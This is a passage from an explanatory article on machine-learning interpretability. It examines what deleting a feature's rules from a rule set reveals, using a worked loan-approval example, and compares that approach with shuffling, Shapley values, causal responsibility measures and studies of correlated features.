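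They also compared their score with shuffling on 15 datasets by training new decision trees on the five or ten features that each method ranked highest. Accuracy was similar. Their rankings were more stable, agreeing best across different training samples on eight of the datasets, compared with one for shuffling. These results support using the score to identify features that are useful for prediction. The tests don't show what would happen to the original rule set without a feature, because they used new trees.

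The score can be far from the effect of deletion, because it is calculated for each rule separately. We again treat the full loan list's classes as correct. Rule 4 matches 450 of the 475 people approved and 50 of the 525 others. Without its savings condition it would match everyone, so savings scores (1 − 50/525) × 450/475, or about 0.86. Missed payment scores only 0.28 in rule 1 and 0.33 in rule 3, even though deleting rule 4, as we saw, changes nobody's class.

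*A Random Rule Model* measured how much a model uses each rule and how much worse it predicts without that rule. The model used twelve rules of thumb, such as choosing the lottery with the higher worst outcome, to explain 9,831 choices between two lotteries. A rule's average weight is its average share of the predictions, and its marginal contribution is the proportional rise in error when the rule is removed and the model retrained. The two measures ranked the rules differently. One rule compares the lotteries on their most striking difference in extreme outcomes, and another on the second most striking. The second rule applied to only 41 per cent of the choices and had the lower average weight, but removing it caused one of the largest rises in error. The paper concludes that this rule contributes something the other rules don't replicate.

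The ranking by marginal contribution was also less reliable than the ranking by weight. Between different training samples, the average rank correlation was 0.93 for the weights and 0.44 for the marginal contributions. In a typical choice, about six rules applied and agreed with the majority of people, so when one was deleted, several others usually still supported the same answer.

### Backup causes

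The same thing happens to individual applicants. After we delete the missed-payment rules, the list still refuses someone with no job, a missed payment and low savings, because rule 2 now applies instead of rule 1. If we judge by the change in class, the missed payment made no difference, although it appears in the rule that originally applied.

That judgement rests on the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome anyway, as with 225 of the 275 people refused under the loan list. Deleting only the missed-payment rules cancels 25 refusals and deleting only the savings rules cancels a different 25, but deleting both groups cancels all 275. Adding up the separate deletions would leave 225 refusals without a cause in either feature.

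Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the problem with an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter passes the but-for test, since the candidate would have won 10–1. They therefore ask whether the outcome would depend on a given fact in some other *contingency*, in which certain other facts are different. If five of the other voters had switched sides, the remaining vote would have decided the election. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

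1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of changes needed to reach such a contingency. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because no changes are needed. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

For our applicant, only one other fact has to change for the missed payment to matter. If savings were not low, the missed payment would make the difference between refusal and approval, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The lack of a job has a degree of 1, because the same person would go to review if employed. Over all 275 refusals, a missed payment has an average degree of responsibility of 1/2, although it causes only 25 of them, or 9 per cent, by the but-for test.

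What about the low savings? If we consider only the inputs and the final class, the situation is symmetrical and savings also gets 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern have another example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Once their model includes which rock hits, Suzy gets 1/2 and Billy gets 0. Rule 1 also gets there first, so if we count which rule decided as part of what happened, savings gets 0. (Both calculations exclude impossible contingencies, such as an accurate throw that misses an intact bottle, or a rule that meets its conditions and is the first to match but doesn't decide.)

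The symmetrical answer seems better here. Swapping rules 1 and 2 wouldn't change anyone's class, but it would swap the degrees of 1/2 and 0. It would be odd if the reason for a person's refusal depended on which of two refusal rules came first in the list. The order would matter more if the lender actually checked payments first and stopped there.

There is some evidence that degrees of responsibility match ordinary judgement. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a group game in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people assigned responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did. This is a reason to use the measure when explaining a decision to the person concerned, but someone who wants to know what the shortened list would do still needs deletion.

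### From the rule set to the model

If the lender makes decisions using the loan list itself, everything so far is about the model. But suppose the lender uses a neural network and somebody extracted the four rules from it. The network contains no rules to delete, so we cannot check a deletion result on it directly.

In the rule set, clamping missed payment to "no" gives the same classes as deleting its rules. We can therefore set that input to "no" in the network and check whether it refuses the same 250 people and approves the same 750. If it doesn't, the rules are wrong about how the network uses missed payments. We can't check employment this way, because no single employment value gives the same classes as deleting its rules.

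DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar test from Pornprasit and colleagues (2021). It takes a case that a rule covers, changes the input so that the rule's conditions no longer hold, and runs the original model again. If the rule captures part of the model's real reasoning, the predicted class or its probability should change. Backups complicate the test. For the 225 applicants with two grounds for refusal, the rule set still predicts refusal after the missed payment is removed, so a network that continues to refuse them agrees with the rules. The test therefore has to compare each response with the one that the whole rule set predicts.

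Rules with high fidelity on the original cases can have low fidelity when a feature is changed. Suppose the rules disagree with the network about everyone who has a missed payment but not low savings, and agree about everyone else. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are in that group, fidelity is 95 per cent. Clamping missed payment to "yes" for every applicant increases the group to 500, and fidelity falls to 50 per cent. Rules can also have high fidelity without mentioning a feature that the model uses.

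Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that changing a model's input is a causal experiment even when the features are correlated. They distinguish the facts about a person from the values someone enters into an algorithm. Losing a job may cause a person to miss a payment, but once both are entries in a computer, one can change either without changing the other. The inputs cause the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations in the real world.

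Observing a value therefore differs from setting it. Among the 500 applicants without a missed payment, the loan list refuses 25, or 5 per cent. If we set missed payment to "no" for all 1,000 applicants, it refuses 250, or 25 per cent. The observed figure is lower because people without a missed payment seldom have low savings, so it mixes the effects of the two features, while setting the value isolates the effect of missed payment.

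Janzing and colleagues criticised the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. SHAP uses *Shapley values*, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features. Their example is a function that returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with the same probability. The average output is 1/2. When both inputs are 1, observing x₂ first shows that x₁ is also 1, which raises the expected output by 1/2. Observing x₂ second changes nothing. The average over the two orders gives x₂ a credit of 1/4, although the function does not use it. If we set x₂ to 1 instead of observing it, and let x₁ vary as usual, the expected output stays at 1/2 and x₂ gets no credit. Rule deletion also avoids this error, because a feature that appears in no rule has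 no rules to delete.

They supported the argument with experiments on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, in which setting values gave more accurate credits than observing them. These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models were linear and the correct credit was defined as a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For a linear model, the method of setting values calculates exactly that, so only estimation error could make it inaccurate. The example with two inputs is more convincing, because nobody would claim that the function uses x₂.

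Chen and colleagues later argued that neither method is right in general. An explanation of how the function works should give x₂ no credit. But x₂ is as informative about the outcome as x₁, so ignoring it would mislead someone who wants to know which measurements carry that information. Their objection doesn't affect the use of clamping to test extracted rules, because those tests are about the model, but what they correctly show about the model may not be true of the data.

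### From the model to the world

A lender might also hope to learn why people default. If changing the missed-payment input changes the model's prediction of default, does that mean missing a payment causes default?

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) work out when this inference is valid. They define a feature's *average model intervention effect* as the average difference in the predicted probability of the outcome when the feature is set to 1 and to 0, with all other features unchanged. For refusals in the loan list, the effect of missed payments would be 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. They stress that such an effect is only an association. A model can predict more drownings when we raise ice cream sales, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

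They prove that the effect is non-zero for exactly those features that are direct causes of the outcome, provided that:

- the data include every relevant variable;
- no feature is itself a consequence of the outcome, as a letter from a debt collector would be;
- the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure, with none hidden because two influences happen to cancel;
- the model reproduces the probability of the outcome exactly for every combination of features.

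A short rule list will rarely meet the last condition, because it gives a class rather than a probability and leaves out details to stay short. Even when all four conditions hold, the result concerns only *direct* causes. If losing a job leads to default only through missed payments, a model that already includes missed payments will show no effect of employment, even though unemployment still leads to default.

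In practice, some causes are always unmeasured. If one of them has no cause or effect among the features, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method can't support a causal reading. If every unmeasured direct cause has a cause or effect among the features, the method still finds the direct causes or proxies for them, but it can also pick out features that are neither.

Suppose unrecorded financial trouble causes both missed payments and default. People also miss payments through forgetfulness, unless they pay by automatic transfer. A missed payment is therefore a worse sign for someone who pays automatically, since forgetfulness can't explain it. An accurate model will use the method of payment, and changing that input will change its predictions, even though automatic payment has no effect on default. Cheng and colleagues show that a further test can catch the error of mistaking such an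 input for a cause. The method of payment is unrelated to default when considered by itself, whereas a direct cause would be related to it. Some false results can pass the test, but Cheng and colleagues report that these were rare in their experiments on partly simulated data.

Missed payments pass the test because they are associated with default. Cheng and colleagues accept them as a suitable substitute for the unrecorded financial trouble, which is reasonable if the aim is to check that a model has learned a real pattern. A substitute isn't enough for someone who wants to prevent defaults. Erasing a missed payment from an applicant's file would change the prediction, but the applicant would still be in financial trouble and just as likely to default.

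## Why the remaining rules cannot be read one at a time

A rule's effect on the cases it matches depends partly on the other rules and on how the model combines them. Deleting some rules can therefore change what the rest do, even though their wording stays the same. For example, a rule that never decided a case in the full set may decide hundreds in the shorter one.

### Unwritten conditions in a rule list

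Every rule in a list has the unwritten condition that no earlier rule matched. Rule 4 of the loan list approves anyone who does not have low savings. That describes 500 applicants, but the rule decides only 450 of them, because the other 50 have a missed payment and rules 1 and 3 decide them first. Once we delete the missed-payment rules, rule 4 decides all 500.

We can write the hidden conditions out. The result is a set in which exactly one rule matches each applicant, so the order no longer matters:

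1. If the applicant has a missed payment and is not employed, refuse.
2. If the applicant has low savings, has no missed payment and is not employed, refuse.
3. If the applicant has a missed payment and is employed, review.
4. If the applicant has no missed payment and does not have low savings, approve.
5. If the applicant has low savings, has no missed payment and is employed, approve.

Rule 5 replaces the default. This set gives everyone the same class as the list, but every rule now mentions missed payment, up from 2 of 4 in the list. Deleting the feature's rules therefore removes the whole set. If we approve everyone who matches no rule, 525 people change class instead of 275.

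Hidden conditions matter even more when an algorithm has learned the list. *A Study of Probability Estimation Techniques for Rule Learning* (Sulzmann and Fürnkranz, 2009) describes how the rule learner RIPPER builds one. RIPPER first learns rules that separate the rarest class from all the others. It then takes each remaining class except the most frequent, in order of increasing frequency, and learns rules that separate it only from the classes more frequent than it. The most frequent class gets no rules and becomes the default.

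Suppose refusals are the rarest class, followed by reviews and then approvals. RIPPER tests the review rules against approved applicants but never against refused ones, so a review rule can match most of the refused applicants without penalty. This does no harm in the full list, because the refusal rules come first. If we delete some of the refusal rules, the review rules can classify applicants that RIPPER never tested them on.

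The inTrees method, which extracts a rule list from a random forest, similarly re-evaluates the remaining candidates after choosing each rule. Mairhöfer and colleagues explain that it does this using only the cases that no chosen rule covers yet. An error of 5 per cent for the sixth rule would therefore refer only to cases that the first five did not cover. It would be a poor guide to the sixth rule's reliability if deleting an earlier rule made it apply to other cases.

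### Ties, votes and weights

RIPPER can also learn an unordered rule set, with rules for each class that separate it from all the others. If several rules match a case, the one with the highest estimated probability for its class decides. Sulzmann and Fürnkranz point out that a small change in one rule's probability can therefore change which rule decides, and so change the predicted class, whereas in a decision tree the class depends only on the probabilities at a single leaf.

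The winner can even depend on the formula for the probability. If a rule matches n training cases, and n₁ of them belong to its class, the simplest estimate is n₁ / n. The *Laplace estimate* makes rules with few cases less extreme:

(n₁ + 1) / (n + number of classes).

Suppose there are two classes and an applicant matches two rules. The refusal rule matches 3 training cases, all refusals, and the approval rule matches 100, of which 95 are approvals. The simple estimate is 1.00 for the refusal rule and 0.95 for the approval rule, so the applicant is refused. The Laplace estimates are 0.80 and 0.94, so the applicant is approved. Deleting the refusal rule would therefore change the applicant's class only under the simple estimate, and the wording of the rules does not show which estimate is used.

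Other methods combine the rules' predictions instead of choosing one. Node Harvest takes a weighted average of the predictions of all the rules that match. An applicant might match three rules, which predict default with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.38. If we delete the first rule, the method divides by the remaining weight, 0.5, and the prediction falls to 0.16. The second rule's share of the total weight rises from 30 to 60 per cent.

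In SIRUS, another method for turning forests into rules, a rule contributes to every prediction because it has one value for cases that satisfy its conditions and another for cases that don't. The model multiplies the value that applies by the rule's weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Suppose a rule has a weight of 0.5, and its value is 0.40 for applicants with a missed payment and 0.10 for everyone else. Deleting it lowers the predicted risk by 0.20 for people with a missed payment and by 0.05 for people without one. If half the applicants have a missed payment, raising the constant by 0.125 would keep the average prediction the same, but predictions for people without a missed payment would be 0.075 higher than before the deletion.

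The table compares these methods with RuleFit, the weighted sum of rules introduced earlier, and with simple voting.

| How the rules combine | Whose output can change | Effect on the surviving rules |
|---|---|---|
| First match decides (inTrees) | Cases that a deleted rule decided | May decide more cases |
| Most probable match decides (unordered RIPPER) | Cases that a deleted rule decided | May decide more cases |
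| Weighted vote | Cases that match a deleted rule | Larger share of the vote |
| Weighted average (Node Harvest) | Cases that match a deleted rule | Larger share of the average |
| Weighted sum (RuleFit) | Cases that match a deleted rule | Same contribution as before |
| Weighted sum with a value for non-matches (SIRUS) | Every case | Same contribution as before |

RuleFit estimates all its coefficients together, so each one is the right size only when the other rules are present. This is a problem for reading one rule at a time, even though RuleFit looks like the safest of these methods to read that way.

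### Rules that contradict each other

Two rules *negatively overlap* if they conclude different classes and some possible case satisfies both. This definition comes from Siala and colleagues, who use background knowledge to exclude impossible cases, such as an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000. For each pair of rules with different classes, their program searches for a case that satisfies both rules and the background knowledge.

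In tests of rule sets learned by two software packages, Orange and Boomer, an average of about 50 per cent of the pairs of rules overlapped in Orange's sets and 99 per cent in Boomer's. Boomer's figure is high because Boomer gains accuracy by combining many overlapping rules. Both figures count pairs of rules, not the cases that match both rules. For example, the rules "if the applicant is under 20, refuse" and "if the applicant owns three houses, approve" overlap, although hardly anyone under 20 owns three houses.

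*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead counted the cases where rules conflicted, using 2,100 rule sets that imitate 700 small neural networks trained on 14 tasks. Depending on the task and the variant of the method, between 2 and 88 per cent of test cases on average matched rules for more than one class. Conflicts were common even when the rules predicted well. On one set of credit data, a variant with an F1 score of 0.87 had conflicting rules for 79 per cent of cases.

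When rules in these sets conflict, the one with the highest accuracy on the cases used to build the set determines the output. Some rules decided none of those cases. When Müller and colleagues removed them, the sets shrank by between 5 and 16 per cent on average, depending on the variant, and their outputs on those cases stayed the same.

Such idle rules still count towards feature usage, and they can start to affect predictions after a deletion. Suppose a set contains a savings rule that a more accurate missed-payment rule always overrides. The sets with and without the savings rule give the same predictions on all the data. But if we delete the missed-payment rules from both, one set uses the savings rule for cases where the other uses the default.

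Rules extracted to explain individual predictions also sometimes contradict each other. An *anchor* is a rule whose conditions are meant to be sufficient for one particular prediction. Siala and colleagues generated anchors for four kinds of model on three datasets and found negative overlap in all twelve combinations, in 0.25 to 9.4 per cent of pairs. A reader who takes an anchor as a general truth about the model may therefore find another anchor that contradicts it.

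### Conditions that have no effect

Strict deletion removes any rule with a condition that mentions the feature, so it matters whether the rule needs that condition. Siala and colleagues call a condition *redundant* if the rules for each class match the same cases without it. They show that a condition can be redundant in two ways.

*Local redundancy* means that one condition in a rule follows from the others. In the paper's example, only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so "age over 10" has no effect in a rule that also requires a salary. Deleting every rule that mentions age would still remove this one, and some people would lose their class even though the age condition had no effect on it.

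*Global redundancy* means that the extra cases a rule matches when we drop a condition already match other rules for the same class. Rule 2 in the written-out loan set refuses people who have low savings, no missed payment and no job. If we drop "no missed payment", the rule also matches people with a missed payment, low savings and no job, but rule 1 already refuses them, so nobody's class changes. The shorter rule 2 no longer mentions missed payments, so it stays when we delete the missed-payment rules. It still refuses 250 people, which reduces the number who change class from 525 to 275.

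Redundant conditions were rare in Orange's and Boomer's rule sets but common in decision trees. Siala and colleagues found globally redundant conditions in at least 175 of 196 classification trees built with the popular package scikit-learn, which chooses each split in turn without looking ahead. In the affected trees, an average of 33 per cent of conditions were globally redundant. The average was still 10 per cent in affected trees from a second program, which searches for the best tree as a whole.

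*Relevance-Aware Rule* explains why trees retain such conditions. A tree-building algorithm chooses a split for all the cases at that point in the tree, and every rule further down inherits the resulting condition, whether or not the condition is relevant to that rule. A class's share before the split is the weighted average of its shares in the two branches, so if the share rises in one branch, it must fall in the other.

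In one of the paper's examples, 70 of 100 borrowers default. A split puts 40 borrowers in one branch, where 36 default (90 per cent), and 60 in the other, where 34 default (57 per cent). A rule further down the second branch may still predict default, even though the condition it inherited from the split made default less likely. The paper treats such a condition as suspect but not automatically irrelevant, because it may identify people for whom the prediction is less certain.

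A rule's condition is certainly irrelevant when failing it leads straight to the same conclusion. Suppose one branch of a split ends immediately in "refuse", and a rule further down the other branch also concludes "refuse". We can drop the split's condition from that rule, because anyone who fails it is refused on the first branch.

Rule deletion works worst when the feature is tested at the top of the tree. Every rule includes that first test, so deleting the feature's rules removes the entire tree, even rules whose conclusions don't depend on the feature.

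*Relevance-Aware Rule* measured how many conditions one could drop from trees of up to six levels, trained on eight datasets. Two methods that guarantee the same predictions shortened 30 to 40 per cent of the rules, removing about a quarter of the conditions in each shortened rule. A more permissive method, published by Quinlan in 1987, shortened over 96 per cent of the rules, but more than half of the test cases then matched rules for opposite classes, which never happens in the original trees. A fourth method, which allows a rule's reliability to change only within a set tolerance, shortened just over 70 per cent of the rules and caused conflicts in 2 to 3 per cent of cases. Removing redundant conditions before a deletion therefore makes sense, but removing conditions too freely leaves rules that contradict each other.

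### Sound rules that do harm together

*Sociopathic Knowledge Bases* (Wilkins and Ma, 1989) calls a rule set *sociopathic* if each rule is good by itself but some subset of the rules performs better than the whole set. The paper studies rules that provide evidence for or against a diagnosis. Each rule has a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1, and the model combines the factors of all the rules that match.

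One of Wilkins and Ma's rules supports a diagnosis of infection with the bacterium *Klebsiella*, with a certainty factor of 0.77, if the patient has had surgery and has a particular type of infection. Among 104 training cases, it matches 10 of the 23 patients with *Klebsiella* and 8 of the 81 without. Requiring neurosurgery instead of any surgery reduces the false matches from eight to two, but it also raises the certainty factor to 0.92, which makes the two remaining errors harder for other rules to outweigh. They argue that rules based on probabilities are bound to be wrong sometimes, and that an error is not enough reason to rewrite one.

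They use an example with six rules and ten cases to illustrate harmful interactions. The model adds up the certainty factors and diagnoses the disease if the total is above zero. The full set gets two cases wrong. Deleting R1, which supports the diagnosis, and R4, which counts against it, corrects both errors and causes no new ones. But deleting R4 alone would cause an error in a case that the full set gets right, so whether deleting R4 helps depends on whether R1 is still there. For this reason, someone who corrected the errors one case at a time might keep R4 and delete R5 instead. After that, no further deletion could remove all the errors.

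Wilkins and Ma also tried their method on 112 solved cases from the library of Mycin, an early medical expert system. The method deleted 21 of about 370 rules, and the number of correct diagnoses rose from 73 to 80. Correct diagnoses of primary brain tumours rose from 3 to 10, but those of bacterial meningitis fell from 14 to 12. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the method chose its deletions using the same 112 cases. Wilkins and Ma acknowledged that one experiment is not enough and planned to test the method on separate cases. The small example is more persuasive, because it is only meant to show that such interactions are possible.

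If accuracy rises when we delete a feature's rules, as it did in the authorship experiments described earlier, we can't conclude that the feature was uninformative or that its rules were wrong, because the rules may have been sound but combined badly with the others. Similarly, deleting a rule may cause errors only because another rule in the set leads the model to a wrong answer.

### How people read rules

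There is little direct evidence on whether people make the mistake of reading rules one at a time. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) reviewed twenty biases and mental shortcuts that could lead people to misread learned rules, and suggested ways to counter them. They found no studies of these biases that focused on machine learning, so they drew their conclusions from general psychology. Those results give reason to expect errors but don't measure how often people make them when reading learned rules.

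*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, is about how plausible rules are, which wouldn't settle the matter either. "If the applicant does not have low savings, approve" is a plausible rule, and its wording is the same whether it decides 450 cases or 500. In an experiment to test for the mistake, people would have to predict what a rule set will do after a deletion.

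According to Wilkins and Ma, one lesson of the research on Mycin was that rules written by hand cannot be completely independent of each other. Experts consider related rules when they write a new one, particularly when they decide how much weight to give it. A reader who looks at that weight in isolation lacks information that the expert had.

### What simpler rule sets avoid

Some of these faults are specific to large, overlapping rule sets, and a careful modeller can avoid them, but different designs avoid different faults.

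Ordering the rules eliminates ties and votes, and it limits the effects of a deletion to the cases the deleted rules decided. But ordering only hides contradictions. Rule 3 of the loan list sends some people to review who also match rule 4, which would approve them. Deleting rule 3 reveals this conflict. Siala and colleagues left lists out of their study because lists are difficult to explain. Finding a minimal set of features that guarantees a list's decision is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large list.

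In a rule set without negative overlap, each rule gives its class to every case it matches. This remains true after a deletion, because no surviving rule gives those cases a different class. Siala and colleagues prove that if the set also has no redundant conditions, and each condition requires a feature to have one particular value, the features in a matching rule form a minimal set that guarantees the class. The surviving rules of such a set can be read one at a time, but they don't show what happens to cases that have lost their only rule, because that depends on the default.

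Decision trees have no negative overlap, but they contain redundant conditions, so a deletion often removes too much. Dropping those conditions first helps, although Siala and colleagues warn that the order can affect the result. Two people who start with the same tree may therefore delete different rules.

Small rule sets can have these faults too. The loan list has four rules and a default, and Wilkins and Ma's example has six rules. But people can check how the rules in a small set interact by running the full and shortened sets on every combination of feature values. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, while thirty give more than a billion.

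## Correlated features in calculation and simulation

When two features tend to go together, rules on either one can give the same result in many cases. In the earlier loan list, 225 of the 275 refused applicants match both the missed-payment rules and the savings rules, so deleting either group cancels only 25 refusals, but deleting both cancels all 275.

### Single and joint deletion

The rules let one feature back up another, but the correlation determines how many people this affects. Suppose half the applicants still have a missed payment and half still have low savings, but the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations contains 250 people. If half of each group is employed, the list refuses 375 people. Deleting either feature's rules cancels 125 refusals, and deleting both cancels all 375. The separate effects now add up to two-thirds of the joint effect, compared with less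 than a fifth in the original population under the same rules.

A simple measure of backup for a pair of features is

gap = effect of deleting both − effect of deleting one − effect of deleting the other.

For missed payments and savings, the gap is 275 − 25 − 25 = 225, the number of people with two grounds for refusal. For missed payments and employment, it is 275 − 25 − 275 = −25. Rule 1 mentions both of these features, so deleting either one removes it, and the 25 refusals that depend on it alone are subtracted twice. A positive gap means that separate rules for the two features mostly refuse the same people, and a negative gap means that the features mostly appear together in the same rules. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the two effects can cancel.

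### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values divide the 275 refusals among the features without double counting. To compute them, we delete the features one after another, record how many refusals each deletion cancels, and average each feature's count over every possible order.

| Order of deletion | Missed payment | Low savings | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, savings, employment | 25 | 250 | 0 |
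| Missed payment, employment, savings | 25 | 0 | 250 |
| Savings, missed payment, employment | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| Savings, employment, missed payment | 0 | 25 | 250 |
| Employment, missed payment, savings | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| Employment, savings, missed payment | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 175 |

The averages always add up to the total number of refusals, here 275, because the deletions in each row together cancel every refusal. Each average is the number of refusals we should expect a feature's deletion to cancel if we delete the features in random order. This is a reasonable way to divide the total, and it treats missed payments and savings equally, as the symmetry of the example requires.

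But no deletion in the table cancels 50 refusals. Deleting the missed-payment rules cancels 25, 250 or none, depending on what has already been deleted, and the average hides this. A different rule set could have the same Shapley values. Suppose one rule refuses 50 people for missed payments, another refuses 50 other people for low savings, and a third refuses 175 others for having no job. The Shapley values are again 50, 50 and 175, but deleting the missed-payment rule now cancels 50 refusals whatever else we delete. Someone who sees only the three averages can't tell whether one feature's rules would still refuse the same people after another's were deleted.

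The Shapley values also depend on what we count. If we count all changes of class instead of refusals, deleting everything changes 525 decisions, and the values are 175 for missed payments, 50 for savings and 300 for employment. The value for missed payments is now 3.5 times the value for savings, because all the reviews depend on missed payments.

### How learning algorithms choose between correlated features

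Correlation also affects which rules an algorithm learns. Compare two rule sets for the same 1,000 applicants, both of which approve anyone who matches no rule. Set A has one rule, which refuses unemployed people with a missed payment. Set B has that rule and another that refuses unemployed people with low savings. The sets agree on 975 applicants, so an algorithm might learn either one. Yet deleting the missed-payment rule cancels 250 refusals in set A and 25 in set B. The applicants are the same, so this tenfold difference comes from which set the algorithm learned.

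Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, observed both kinds of choice. They created 24 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 cases and two features, X1 and X2. In half of the sets, the class was the XOR of the two features. It was positive when exactly one of two conditions held, so a perfect prediction needed both features. In the other half, the class was the opposite of X1 ("NOT"), and X2 had no effect of its own. The correlation between the features was 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, and the researchers flipped none, a quarter or half of the class labels to add noise.

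They trained a decision tree and a random forest on each set and measured each feature's importance by how much splitting on it helped separate the classes. The table shows the results for NOT without noise, where every model was 100 per cent accurate.

| Correlation | Tree: X1 | Tree: X2 | Forest: X1 | Forest: X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
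| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

With a correlation of 1, either feature predicts the class perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one. But the single tree used only X1, while the forest divided the importance almost equally between the two. If we wrote the tree as rules, there would be no X2 rules to delete, and deleting the X1 rules would remove the whole set. Rules from the forest would include both features, and either could replace the other.

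Features can get unequal credit even when they are uncorrelated. In the XOR sets without noise or correlation, both features mattered equally, but the forest gave them credit of 0.69 and 0.31. That forest was only 85 per cent accurate, so it had learned the relationship imperfectly.

Ayad and colleagues also compared several methods of explaining single predictions, including SHAP, with what they took to be the true importance of each feature. None matched it on average across the data sets. This part of the study is less convincing, because the "true" values depend partly on how importance is defined. In the NOT sets, for example, they set X2's true importance equal to its correlation with X1, although X2 doesn't affect the class. Their formula for noisy XOR data gives each feature an importance of 0.25 when half the labels are flipped, even though no feature can then predict the class.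 The figures for trees and forests in the table don't depend on these definitions.

Trees can also select correlated features over others that matter more. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, using twelve features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus noise. Features X1 to X4 had a correlation of 0.9 with one another and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight features were independent. Of these, X5 to X8 had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect.

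A tree's first split depends on each feature's relationship with the outcome, taken separately, and that relationship includes the effects of any correlated features. X4 has a weight of 0, but its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. X5 has a large effect but isn't correlated with the other features, so its covariance is only −5. As these covariances suggest, when the forests had several features to choose from, they used X3 and X4 for the first split more often than X5 and X6. Later splits removed most of this advantage because they account for the features already used on the same branch. The forests still used X3 and X4 more often than X7 and X8, whose weights were the same size.

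High feature usage in rules taken from such a forest may therefore mean only that the feature is correlated with something important. Feature usage can also understate a feature's importance, as the single trees in the NOT experiment show.

### Shuffling and unrealistic cases

Most simulations of correlated features have tested shuffling, usually by measuring how much it raises a model's error. Strobl and colleagues ran their simulation 500 times and found that shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. They explained that the forests use these features too readily, and that shuffling a feature breaks its link with the other features as well as with the outcome. The rise in error reflects both broken links, although only the link with the outcome is of interest.

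*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains why the second break matters. A model learns from realistic combinations of values, and shuffling creates unrealistic ones. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces as many predictions for pregnant men as for pregnant women. In the loan population, 100 people have either a missed payment or low savings, but not both. Shuffling missed payments raises this number to 500 on average. A lender who wrote the rules by hand may have considered every combination, but a learning algorithm has to extrapolate to those that were rare in its training data.

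They tested this with ten features and an outcome that was again a weighted sum plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had no effect, and the other four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two features could be correlated, with a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. In simulations with 2,000 cases, they trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models, then ranked the features by shuffling. Without correlation, all the models gave the correct order. With correlation, the forests and networks ranked the first two features above the other three with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still gave the correct order.

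The linear models serve as a control because they were given the same unrealistic cases. They extended a straight-line relationship to those cases, which was correct because the true relationship was linear. Shuffling is therefore misleading when features are correlated and a flexible model extrapolates poorly beyond its training data. Larger samples eliminated the overstatement when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

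A second experiment shows how an irrelevant feature can appear to matter in a forest. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. In almost all of the 200 training cases, x₁ and x₂ were both high or both low. There, the forest's predictions correctly did not depend on x₂. But shuffling could pair a high x₁ with a low x₂, a combination with hardly any training cases. Some trees grouped such a case with the high values and others with the low values, so the prediction depended on x₂. The same can happen with rules read from trees, because a rule's conditions may extend into a region where the rule was never tested.

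Deleting a feature's rules avoids unrealistic cases because it leaves the applicants unchanged, but the remaining rules may still be applied to cases they did not handle before.

Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that others had already seen these patterns, including Toloşi and Lengauer, whose 2011 paper is about how feature rankings become unreliable when features are correlated. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also attribute the errors to extrapolation. They propose three ways of restricting the artificial cases and report theoretical and numerical results in which these restrictions reduce or eliminate it.

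Some researchers argue that a high score for a correlated feature is not necessarily a mistake. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found that ordinary shuffling gave correlated features a larger share of the importance when features affected the outcome, but was unbiased when none did. They argue that whether the larger share counts as bias depends on the application. In genetics, for example, high scores for a group of correlated markers may help researchers find the variant responsible. A letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, similarly calls this behaviour "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance.

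Shuffling can also give scores that are too low. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* notes that this happens when different combinations of features allow the same prediction, and cites a study of gene activity in prostate cancer as an example. The same backup effect makes single deletions understate the importance of missed payments and savings.

### Remedies and their costs

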